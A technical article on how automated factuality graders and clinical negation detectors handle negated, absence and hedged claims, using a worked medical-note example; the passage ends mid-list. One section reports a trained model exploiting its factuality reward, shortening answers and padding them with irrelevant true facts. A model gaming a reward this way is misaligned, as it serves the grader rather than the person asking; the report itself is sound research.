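# Negation and absence claims in automated factuality checking

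## What a factuality grader does, and the negative statements it meets

A factuality grader is an automatic system that compares a text, usually written by a language model, with a body of evidence and scores how much of the text is true. Researchers use the scores to rank language models and, increasingly, to train them by rewarding answers that score well.

Ordinary texts contain many statements that something is not so, and medical notes are full of them. Take this short invented one:

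> The patient denies fever and chest pain. There is no effusion. Pneumonia is possible. He has no known drug allergies.

"Denies" is the usual medical word for answering no when a doctor asks. An effusion is a build-up of fluid, here around the lungs. A grader that handles "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" well can still misjudge any of these four sentences.

### From text to score

Most graders work in four steps. An extractor splits the text into short, separate claims. A search step fetches evidence for each claim. A verifier, usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score.

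*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later factuality graders. The researchers asked three language-model products for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Human annotators corrected the list and checked every fact against English Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to check, so the researchers also built an automatic version. For each fact, it retrieves Wikipedia passages, gives them to a language model with the fact and the question "True or False?", and uses the model's answer as the verdict.

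For each of the three products, the best automatic variant came within two percentage points of the human score. This agreement is between averages, so it doesn't show that the verdicts on single facts were correct. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its averages were often too high. The smaller model made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out in the average.

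SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the design from biographies to open questions and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two steps that SAFE adds after extraction. The first rewrites vague claims, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and the second discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. The paper reports that the second step also discards claims worth checking. Its own grader, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier up to ten results.

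Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, report that the average search snippet has only about 24 words, so their grader fetches the whole web page (about 7,000 words on average) and picks out the relevant passages. It skips the search for claims on which the extractor is already confident. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a single model to do the entire job, including grouping related claims, deciding whether to search, and reusing what it has found. This reduces the number of searches to about three per text, compared with about sixteen for the earlier grader that searched least in their comparison. AI companies also have in-house graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one in which the company's o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, and further copies of o3 with a web browser check them in batches of ten.

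OpenAI reports that human checkers agreed with 75% of the verdicts from a related grader, which runs on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. Other audits find errors in both directions. Zheng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model as a verifier, without search and before any special training, and it accepted about 89% of the claims it should have rejected. Their training cut this to 42% on one benchmark and 36% on another. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that VeriScore tended instead to reject claims it should have accepted. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The direction of a grader's errors therefore depends on the verifier and its evidence, and a rejection can be much less trustworthy than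 an acceptance.

### Precision and recall

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. If a grader extracts $T$ claims and finds support for $S$ of them, precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

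An answer with one safe sentence can have perfect precision. Recall is meant to catch this: it is the share of the facts an answer ought to contain that it does contain. Computing it takes a list of expected facts, and for an open question nobody usually has one. SAFE puts a number, $K$, in place of the list:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

Suppose an answer has 25 claims, 15 of them supported, and $K$ is 20. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and the combined score is about 0.67.

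VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims across all the models under comparison, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. Amatya and colleagues changed the pool of models and saw the score of identical answers move by more than 0.1. A worse problem for negative statements and omissions is that $K$ is only a count, so an answer with at least $K$ supported but trivial claims gets full recall even if it omits the one fact the reader needed. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

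Where a list of facts does exist, a grader can use it. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines recall and precision against a checklist of facts with a separate term for the truthfulness of any claims the answer adds beyond it.

### From score to reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore as a reward during training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each question, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score, then makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, if four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the adjusted scores are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.

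Training here depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so a grading error that lowers all four scores equally has no effect. An error that depends on wording does affect the training update, for example when the grader penalizes "there is no effusion" but not an answer that doesn't mention effusion.

Speed was one obstacle. The original VeriScore needs about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues got this below five seconds by running the steps in parallel. The other obstacle was that the policy learned to exploit the reward. Precision alone led to much shorter answers. Rewarding detail as well left an opening for padding: asked who Leon Wildes is, one early model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to a long run of correct facts about immigration law. Their final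 reward has three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats a reference answer}].$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

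The trained model's precision rose by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks. Amatya and colleagues did not see similar gains when they repeated the method, but they used a tenth of the published training steps, so their result is weak evidence against it. Their finding that the method rewards true claims even when they are irrelevant to the prompt seems more robust, since 36% of their trained model's biographies contained such irrelevant claims.

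*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares the VeriScore reward, which is a sliding scale, with a binary reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency.

### Negated claims, hedges and silence

The word "negative" covers several things that a grader needs to treat differently.

- A negated claim is a claim that something is not the case, such as "the patient has no fever".
- An absence claim is a negated claim that something does not exist or does not occur anywhere in a stated domain, such as "no trial has tested this drug". A thermometer settles the fever. Settling the claim about trials means knowing about all the trials.
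- A hedged statement carries a mark of uncertainty, such as "pneumonia is possible". It commits the writer neither to pneumonia nor to its absence.
- Silence is the lack of any statement on a matter. The example note has nothing about diabetes, so it asserts neither that the patient has diabetes nor that he is free of it.
- An omission is silence about something that the text should have stated, as when a discharge summary leaves out the blood thinner that the patient takes.

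The extractor can extract negated claims, absence claims and hedged statements, but not silence or omission, so those two never enter the $T$ in the precision formula. Whether a silence is an omission depends on the text's purpose, and a grader can determine that only from a list of expected facts or a substitute for one.

### Two labels or three

FActScore and VeriScore use two labels in scoring: supported and not supported. Other graders use three: supported, refuted (the evidence contradicts the claim) and insufficient (the evidence does not settle it).

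VeriScore shows how much information the shorter scheme loses. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, using three verdicts. The evidence supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%), and was inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" label. Only about one in sixteen of the 144 claims under that label had evidence against it. As Amatya and colleagues point out, a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same label as a false one.

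Schemes with more than two labels are often reduced to two when the score is computed. Wan and colleagues let their verifier choose among five labels, but the score counts both "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" as non-supported. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, separates refuted claims from insufficient ones and leaves the insufficient ones out of precision, which it calculates as supported claims divided by supported plus refuted claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses two labels to build training data and three to evaluate the finished models, and it excludes claims labeled "Not known" from the evaluation score. These differences make precision figures hard to compare across the three works.

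The three-way distinction matters in medicine because a doctor would respond differently to a claim labeled "Not Supported" than to one labeled "Not Addressed". *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels when checking summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. "Not Supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or supports only in part. "Not Addressed" covers claims that the record does not mention, which may be inventions or new information from the clinician.

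Using two negative labels instead of one gives more information, but the extra information is less reliable because people find Not Supported and Not Addressed hard to tell apart. On atomic claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians in that project agreed 88.5% of the time. Agreement was 34.0% where at least one clinician chose Not Supported, and 31.1% where at least one chose Not Addressed. Part of the drop comes from selection, since claims that received a rare label from anyone are more likely to be ones the clinicians disagreed on. But the automatic grader also had trouble with the distinction. On human-written summaries, merging the two negative labels raised its agreement with the clinicians' consensus by 10 to 15%.

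### When the evidence is silent

Evidence may also not address a claim at all, and database theory distinguishes two ways to interpret this. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a small database entry on Marie Curie whose only listed citizenship is Polish. The closed-world reading treats anything missing from the database as false, so she was not an Australian citizen, while on the open-world reading it is unknown whether she was.

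Neither reading works everywhere. The closed-world reading suits a company's list of its own employees, which is complete by design, but it gives a wrong answer about Curie's French citizenship, which her entry lacks. The open-world reading avoids that mistake, but it means a database of positive facts can never justify a "no". Practical systems therefore treat some parts of their data as complete and the rest as open, and they need separate tests to decide which parts to treat as complete.

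Factuality graders apply a reading of missing evidence, though it is seldom explicit. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI by type of error and classed 23.3% of them as "page-level contradiction". One was the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Nothing on Wikipedia contradicts this, but her page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. The researchers reasoned that a true fact of this kind would have been there. This closed-world reading is fair for a film credit but much shakier for an actor's donations to charity, another case in the same category.

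For a negated claim the choice of reading matters even more, because it can turn silence into support. Here is how a verifier should treat the film claim and its negation when the evidence mentions neither:

| Claim | Two labels, explicit support required | Three labels, open-world | Three labels, closed-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* | not supported | insufficient | refuted |
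| Faye did not appear in *Cleopatra* | not supported | insufficient | supported |

One of the two claims must be true, but a two-label grader that requires explicit support rejects both. Such a grader probably rejects true negated claims more often than true positive ones. Razniewski and colleagues call the set of true negative statements "quasi-infinite", so no source can include more than a small fraction of them. For example, Wikipedia lists the films an actress appeared in but rarely mentions films she wasn't in.

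### The example note, graded

Suppose the patient's record contains only this:

> Nursing note: patient reports no fever at home. Chest X-ray: small left pleural effusion; shadow at the base of the right lung, possibly pneumonia. Medication: warfarin.

The four sentences of the example note hold five claims, since "denies fever and chest pain" is two. On the open-world reading the correct verdicts are:

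| Correct claim | Kind | What the record contains | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports no fever | negated | the same report | supported |
| The patient reports no chest pain | negated | nothing on chest pain | insufficient |
| There is no effusion | negated | an effusion on the X-ray | refuted |
| Pneumonia is possible | hedged | the same possibility | supported |
| The patient has no known drug allergies | absence | nothing on allergies | insufficient |

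The wording of the claims matters. "The patient has no fever" would be a stronger claim than the note supports, because the note records only what he reported. "The patient has pneumonia" would be a different claim. An allergy entry that reads "none known" would support the last claim, but a missing entry may only mean that nobody asked.

With two labels, the note's precision is 2 out of 5, or 0.40. If the grader excludes claims labelled insufficient, precision is 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. On the closed-world reading, silence about chest pain and allergies counts as support, so precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.80.

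To calculate recall, suppose a good summary of this record should contain four facts: no reported fever, the effusion, the possible pneumonia and the warfarin, which is a blood thinner. The note states two of them correctly, gets the effusion wrong and omits the warfarin, so its recall is 0.50. The effusion error also lowers all three precision figures, but the missing warfarin does not.

Deleting the sentence about allergies, which may well be true, raises two-label precision from 0.40 to 0.50. On the closed-world reading, the same deletion lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.75.

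## Extracting negative statements without losing or reversing them

The verdicts on the example note depend on the extractor having turned the note's four sentences into the right five claims. An extractor can get this wrong in several ways, and the verifier can't correct the errors because it normally receives the claim and the evidence but not the original sentence.

### Errors on the example note

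The simplest error is dropping a claim. If the extractor outputs nothing for "There is no effusion", the grader never checks that sentence, even if it is the only one in the note that the record contradicts.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can reverse part of its meaning. In "The patient denies fever and chest pain", the single negation cue "denies" applies to both symptoms, so the extractor has to repeat it in each claim. If it doesn't, the output may be "The patient denies fever" and "The patient has chest pain", and the second claim reverses the original meaning.

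An extractor can also keep the negation but change its scope. For example, it might keep the symptoms in one claim and write "The patient does not have both fever and chest pain". With $F$ for fever and $C$ for chest pain, the note means $\neg F \land \neg C$ (neither), while the claim means $\neg(F \land C)$ (not both). A patient with a fever and no chest pain fits the claim but not the note. Clinical language researchers have explicit rules for finding where a scope ends, but a prompted extractor must infer this without them.

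The last error is dropping a limiting phrase. Suppose the note had read "There is no effusion on this scan". Without "on this scan", the claim also covers last week's scan and next week's. The allergy sentence has two limits, "known" and "drug", and "He has no allergies" drops both.

Dropping a qualifier such as "on this scan" is usually harmless in a positive claim, because "there is an effusion on this scan" implies "there is an effusion". Negation reverses the implication, so "no effusion on this scan" does not imply "no effusion". An extractor that shortens all claims the same way will therefore tend to weaken positive claims and strengthen negated ones.

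Hedges are open to similar damage. The extractor may drop "Pneumonia is possible" altogether, or shorten it to "The patient has pneumonia".

### What a dropped or reversed claim does to precision

With two labels and correct extraction, the example note has a precision of 2 out of 5, or 0.40. Here is what happens if the extractor drops or reverses just one claim:

| Claim | Correct verdict | Precision if dropped | Precision if reversed |
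|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports no fever | supported | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| The patient reports no chest pain | insufficient | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| There is no effusion | refuted | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The effusion row is the most worrying. The note is wrong about the effusion, but the reversed claim matches the X-ray, so the note scores higher than it would have with correct extraction.

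In the chest pain row, the reversal does not change the score, because the record does not mention chest pain and a two-label grader rejects both versions. Under the closed-world reading, the same reversal would lower precision from 0.80 to 0.60.

For an answer with $T$ claims and precision $P$, turning a supported claim into an unsupported one costs $1/T$. Dropping a claim has these effects:

$$\Delta P_{\text{supported claim dropped}} = -\frac{1-P}{T-1}, \qquad \Delta P_{\text{unsupported claim dropped}} = +\frac{P}{T-1}.$$

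When an answer is mostly right, dropping a true claim therefore barely lowers precision. Take an answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported. Reversing one supported claim lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.85, while dropping it lowers precision only to about 0.895. With $K$ set to 20, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in both cases. But if the answer has more than $K$ supported claims, dropping one doesn't change recall.

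### What the extraction prompts ask for

According to Song and colleagues, FActScore's extractor takes everything in a sentence, verifiable or not, and processes each sentence without its context. SAFE uses the same prompt with a short task description in front. Nothing in this design would exclude a negated or hedged statement, but the extracted claims are very short, which leaves little room for a limiting phrase. In a sample of 200, they averaged 7 words, compared with 12 for claims that GPT-4 extracted from answers to explanatory questions.

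SAFE's relevance filter can still lose a claim later. When Song and colleagues tried it on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore selects claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and so on are needed to identify it. The prompts exclude opinions, advice, personal experiences and hypotheticals (such as statements with "would be"), but they don't mention negation. It is unclear how the rule applies to "no trial has tested this drug", which describes the absence of an event. The prompts also direct the model's attention to named entities and numbers, and many negated sentences, including "There is no effusion", have neither. However, requiring details of time and place should help preserve a phrase like "on this scan".

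The two VeriScore prompts contain 23 worked examples, and the paper prints five of them. The only negation in those five is inside a quotation. From a sentence about the basketball player Kevin Garnett, the example extracts the claim that Garnett said "you can't get your youth back", which is a positive claim about what he said. The example answer omits the rest of the sentence, which speculates about how his career might have gone elsewhere. The example therefore shows how to discard speculation, but not how to extract a negative claim.

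*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to extract and verify all of an answer's claims in one pass. Its extraction prompt keeps most of VeriScore's rules and also doesn't address negation. A separate prompt, used to choose training questions, includes a negated claim. In the source text, a writer recalls realising that "my catholic school education did not provide the groundwork" for subjects like algebra. The extracted claim is that St. Joseph's catholic school education did not provide this groundwork in 1972. This published model answer makes the broadening error by turning one former pupil's judgement of his own schooling into a negative statement about the school.

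Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research, has the most detailed instructions. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides extraction into three steps. The model first selects sentences with verifiable content and trims off the rest, then resolves ambiguities, and finally splits each sentence into claims. Each step treats negative statements differently.

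The selection step treats sentences about a lack of information as unverifiable, for example one saying that a dataset doesn't cover some topic. The rule seems aimed at chatbot disclaimers, but if read broadly, it could also remove "He has no known drug allergies" or "We found no trials of this drug".

The same step removes most speculation. In one sentence from the researchers' test data, certain organisms faced threats from logging, mining and climate change, and might not survive much longer without conservation. Claimify kept the threats and cut the part about survival, which was both hedged and negated. But it can keep a hedged statement that is attributed to someone. In one example in the prompt, some economists expect a regulation to double production costs, and the statement is left unchanged. Claimify might therefore keep "The radiologist considers pneumonia possible" but remove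 "Pneumonia is possible."

In the second step, Claimify discards a whole sentence if any ambiguity in it remains unresolved. This prevents some reversals, but it can also remove a clear negated claim. One discarded sentence said, citing CNN, that solar power "does not emit greenhouse gas or air pollution" and could dominate the US grid within ten years. The model failed to resolve when the ten years began or whether the forecast was CNN's. Neither ambiguity affects the claim about emissions, but it was discarded with the rest of the sentence.

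The prompt for the third step has one negated example. The source sentence says that many sustainability leaders, like Jane, "do not work directly for a corporation". The example's answer includes "Jane does not work directly for a corporation", which keeps both the negation and the qualifier "directly", but it leaves out the broader statement about many leaders. Later in the same prompt, an example of how to add context in brackets turns "Other agencies decreased their deficit" into a claim that they *increased* it. This looks like a slip, and one bad example among many may do little harm, but it shows the model a reversed claim as correct output.

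*LLMpedia* describes an extractor that produces up to ten claims per encyclopedia article. Each claim must name the subject, state one predicate and avoid opinion or hedging. A model can avoid hedging by skipping the hedged sentence or by extracting it without the hedge. Removing the hedge turns "Pneumonia is possible" into "The patient has pneumonia", which the example record neither supports nor refutes. Since the project excludes insufficient claims from its precision figure, that figure might not reflect this distortion. The ten-claim limit can also drop statements of every kind, because articles in the topic-focused runs averaged 600 to 1,119 words.

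### How researchers have tested extractors

Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's extractor by showing three annotators its claims next to SAFE's for 120 texts and asking which list had the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, but they could answer the question without checking whether each claim kept the meaning of its sentence.

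The researchers also trained a smaller model, Mistral, to imitate GPT-4's extractions. It came close in quality, but they report that its faults included sometimes missing small words and making claims less specific. They don't say whether the missing words ever included "no" or "not".

Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison is more informative. They ran four extractors on 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web search results. The extractors were Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which splits sentences and adds missing context in a single prompt. GPT-4o did the extraction for all four and judged the results.

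| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable information covered | Claims that pass the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

The first column reports an entailment test, which checks whether the claim must be true if the source is true. A reversed claim should fail. The 99% figures cover all claims, so they could hide a high error rate among negated ones. If one claim in twenty were negated and all of Claimify's failures were among those, it would get one negated claim in five wrong and still score 99%. Nothing indicates that the failures are this concentrated. When the researchers checked 80 of the judge's verdicts by hand, the most common faults in failed claims were outside knowledge and invalid inferences. They did not count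 how many failures involved negation.

For the second column, GPT-4o broke each sentence into pieces of information, marked the verifiable ones, and checked whether the extracted claims covered those. By this measure, VeriScore dropped about 44% of the verifiable information, so dropped claims are far more common than claims that misstate their source. The researchers again give no separate figure for negated statements.

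The coverage test can also give an extractor credit for dropping an absence claim. It relies on human labels for whether a sentence contains a factual claim, and under the annotation guidelines, sentences about the chatbot's inability to answer do not. One example in the guidelines is "The search results did not find any indication of X". Dropping such a sentence makes sense when it is an apology for a failed search, but it may be the whole answer if the question was whether any trial has tested a drug.

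The context test, which the researchers call decontextualization, checks whether a claim has lost context that matters to its verdict. In their example, John Smith speaks in favour of government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor outputs "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might then find that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and the grader would reject the claim even though its source sentence was accurate. To detect such cases, a model rewrites the claim with all the available context. The grader then searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor.

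This test works poorly on negated claims, for the same reason that trimming them is risky. It requires the fuller version to imply the original claim. That holds in the John Smith example, but "no effusion on this scan" does not imply "no effusion". A model that follows the rule therefore can't restore "on this scan", and it may report that the claim was already complete.

The entailment test should catch the broadened claim first, and the researchers removed claims that failed it. But the test depends on the accuracy of the entailment judge. In the hand check of 80 claims, the judge made five errors, and in three of those it accepted a claim that the source didn't support.

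Rajendhran and colleagues checked VeriFastScore by hand on a smaller scale. The first author reviewed 401 extracted claims, with their evidence and verdicts, from 21 answers. None of the claims was invented, and only about 1% had lost context in a way that changed the meaning. But the model had left out claims in about 29% of the answers (roughly six of the 21), and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. The review sorted errors by type, such as omission or missing context, but didn't separate negated claims from others. Even if it had, one reviewer and about six affected answers would have provided little evidence about negation.

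The larger automatic test of VeriFastScore uses VeriScore's output as the correct answer. In the realistic setting, VeriFastScore missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore extracted. If VeriScore itself drops a negated claim, that claim is not in the reference list, so the test does not penalize VeriFastScore for dropping it too. The researchers acknowledge that VeriFastScore may learn VeriScore's errors because it was trained on VeriScore's output.

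### Extraction from clinical notes

In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test to the example note. They had four language models split 2,168 real clinical notes into facts, using a version of FActScore's prompt with two clinical examples. The notes were procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries from three American hospital systems.

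They measured fact precision, the share of extracted facts that follow from the note, and fact recall, the share of the note's sentences that follow from the list of facts. If $S$ is now the set of sentences in the note and $C$ the list of extracted facts, then

$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} [C \models s],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the facts together imply the sentence $s$ and 0 if they don't. These figures describe the extractor's work and have nothing to do with whether the note is true. The results for nursing notes were:

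| Model | Facts per sentence | Fact precision | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 97.5% | 88.9% |
| o1-mini | 2.42 | 96.6% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.05 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.58 | 84.1% | 56.6% |

These models are all old, and the best current ones would probably do better. The gap between them still matters for training, where small extractors are useful because they are faster and cheaper. The gap was wider on discharge summaries, where o1-mini produced about 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as Llama 3. On both these summaries and progress notes, Llama 3 extracted facts from only about a fifth of the sentences.

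Medical experts also reviewed extractions from 20 notes. They judged every GPT-4o fact in the sample correct, compared with 45% of Llama 3's. But they found only one of the 20 extractions complete, and some extractions from long notes omitted content despite containing more than 200 facts. In one of the paper's examples, a radiology report, all four models left out the earlier X-ray the radiologist had used for comparison. That omission would be serious for a negated finding such as "no new effusion", because readers need to know about the earlier image to interpret "new".

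Fact precision and fact recall respond differently to the errors on the example note. If "denies fever and chest pain" yields "The patient has chest pain", fact precision falls because the note doesn't imply the claim, and fact recall falls because the facts no longer imply the sentence. Dropping a negative lowers only fact recall. Broadening one, such as changing "no effusion on this scan" to "no effusion", should lower fact precision if the judge detects the difference. The judge was GPT-4o. Clinicians who labelled 1,036 of the same pairs agreed with 86% of its "follows from" verdicts, so it was somewhat too lenient and might accept a slightly broadened negative.

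Munnangi and colleagues report their main results by model and type of note, but not separately for negated sentences. Someone could calculate those figures fairly easily from their dataset, which pairs the sentences of each note with the facts that each model extracted, by marking the negated sentences and recomputing fact recall for those alone.

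## Labelling claims as present, absent or possible: methods from clinical text

Medical researchers met this problem long before factuality graders existed, because they wanted to search patient records. A search for "pneumonia" finds every note that contains the word, including those that read "no pneumonia". Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* that search software usually left words like "no" and "not" out of its index, so it couldn't distinguish notes that reported a disease from notes that ruled it out.

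The same group measured the scale of the problem in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001). They ran a simple program over 42,160 reports that doctors at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center dictated in July 2000. The program marked 39% to 83% of the findings as absent, depending on the type of report. It marked pneumonia as absent in 75% of its mentions, pleural effusion in 76% and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 98%. A search of these reports for pneumonia would therefore return mostly mentions that rule it out.

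Clinical researchers give each finding an assertion status, a label for whether the text presents it as present, absent, possible and so on. Labelling is narrower than fact-checking because the labeller never looks at any evidence. But an extractor can drop or reverse a negation at this step, and clinical researchers have tested labelling methods for twenty-five years.

### NegEx

The program was NegEx. It handles one sentence at a time and uses no grammar:

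1. Delete the punctuation and find the medical terms by looking them up in a list of findings and diseases. From here on, each term counts as one word.
2. Set aside false cues, which contain a negating word but don't negate the finding. "Gram negative", for instance, describes a class of bacteria.
3. Find cues that come before a finding, such as "no", "denies" and "without". Label the finding absent if at most five words separate it from the cue.
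4. Find cues that come after a finding, such as "unlikely", and apply the same limit in the other direction.
5. Leave every other finding as "not absent".

The first version listed 35 phrases. Later versions added false cues such as "no increase" (an effusion that shows no increase is still present) and termination words such as "but", which end a cue's scope early. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the word "but" stops "denies" from applying to "dizziness".

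Here is the first version applied by hand to the example note, assuming that its list of terms includes all five findings:

| Finding | Cue | Words in between | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | denies | none | absent |
| chest pain | denies | fever, and | absent |
| effusion | no | none | absent |
| pneumonia | none | – | not absent |
| drug allergies | no | known | absent |

NegEx applies "denies" to both symptoms, so it doesn't produce the reversed claim "The patient has chest pain". But it still drops the word "known" from the allergy statement and gives possible pneumonia the same label as definite pneumonia.

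The method fails on a sentence that Chapman and colleagues use to explain scope: "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." Infiltrates are abnormal patches in the lung, and sinus tachycardia is a fast heartbeat. Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so the five-word rule labels the tachycardia absent, although the EKG showed it. Adding "and" to the termination words would fix this sentence but cause an error in the example note, where "and" extends the negation from fever to chest pain. To tell the two uses apart, a program has to detect that a new subject and verb follow "and" in the X-ray sentence.

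The window can also be too short. In "no fever, cough, chills, nausea, vomiting, rash or headache", seven words separate "no" from "headache", so NegEx fails to mark "headache" as negated.

To test NegEx, physicians labelled 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. NegEx labelled 316 findings absent, and 267 of those labels were correct, so its precision was 84.5%. The physicians had labelled 343 findings absent, and NegEx found 267 of them, so its recall was 77.8%. An older program that negated everything from the negation cue to the end of the sentence had higher recall (88.3%) but much lower precision (68.4%).

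The researchers listed "versus" as a negation cue, but in phrases like "pneumonia versus bronchitis" it expresses doubt, and all 16 labels it triggered were wrong. Without it, precision would have been 89%. Labels triggered by "not" were correct only 58% of the time, because its scope depends on the meaning of the sentence. "This is not an infection" rules out an infection, while "This is not the source of the infection" implies that there is one.

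Most negations in these records are much simpler. In the larger collection, seven cues accounted for 90% of the negations, and "no" alone for about half. Physicians agreed with 97% of the "absent" labels in a sample of 813. That check was lenient because it counted past illnesses and future possibilities as absent. It also didn't measure how many negations the program missed.

### Labels beyond present and absent

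"Pneumonia is possible" doesn't fit a labelling scheme that has only "present" and "absent". In the 2001 test, the physicians called 164 findings ambiguous, and the researchers counted them as present. Elkin, Brown and colleagues (2005), in *A controlled trial of automated classification of negation from clinical notes*, gave their program a third label, "uncertain", which also covered phrases like "probably not". The program found negations with 97.2% recall and 91.2% precision. But they merged "uncertain" with "positive" in the evaluation, so these scores don't show whether the program recognised hedges.

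Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, kept the cue lists of NegEx and applied the method to other kinds of context. ConText fills in three separate fields for each finding, and each field has a default that changes only if the finding falls within the scope of a cue:

- Negation is "affirmed" by default and can change to "negated".
- Temporality is "recent" by default. It changes to "historical" for a condition that began at least 14 days before the visit, and to "hypothetical" in sentences like "Patient should return if she develops fever".
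- Experiencer is "patient" by default and changes to "other" when, for example, the sentence is about the patient's father.

ConText also drops the five-word limit. A scope normally runs to the end of the sentence unless a termination word stops it. The researchers tested it on 1,620 mentions of 55 respiratory conditions in 90 emergency department reports:

| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
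| Negated | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Historical | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Hypothetical | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Someone other than the patient | 50.0% | 100% |

The last row is based on only eight cases. The negation scores look far better than those of NegEx, but the task was easier because the program had to handle only 55 conditions, and the software that found them had already resolved some negations, such as "afebrile" (without fever). A single physician supplied the correct answers and revised some after comparing them with the system's output.

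Termination words also caused errors. In one report, a patient was told to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her", shortness of breath or swelling. ConText took "her" to mean that the text had moved on to the patient's current state, so it ended the hypothetical scope there and treated the last two symptoms as real.

In 2010, the i2b2 challenge, a competition on shared hospital records, gave the field a common set of six labels for medical problems:

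| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | The patient has pneumonia. |
| Absent | There is no effusion. |
| Possible | Pneumonia is possible. |
| Conditional | He gets short of breath when climbing stairs. |
| Hypothetical | Return if you develop a fever. |
| Associated with someone else | His father had a stroke. |

Each problem gets only one label, which is simpler to score than ConText's three fields but can lose information. For example, "His father never had a stroke" is both negated and about someone else, but an annotator has to pick one label.

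*Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, describes an entry from the research organisation MITRE that combined hand-written patterns with trained classifiers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall as $F_1@K$ does, was 0.934. The score gives every medical problem equal weight, so errors on a rare label hardly affect it.

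### Tuning well and generalising

By the early 2010s, published scores above 90% had led many people in the field to regard negation detection as solved. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested this by moving systems between four collections of text:

- The SHARP corpus contains radiology notes about arterial disease from the Mayo Clinic and notes on breast cancer patients from a Seattle health organisation.
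- The i2b2 corpus contains mostly discharge summaries, from three hospital systems.
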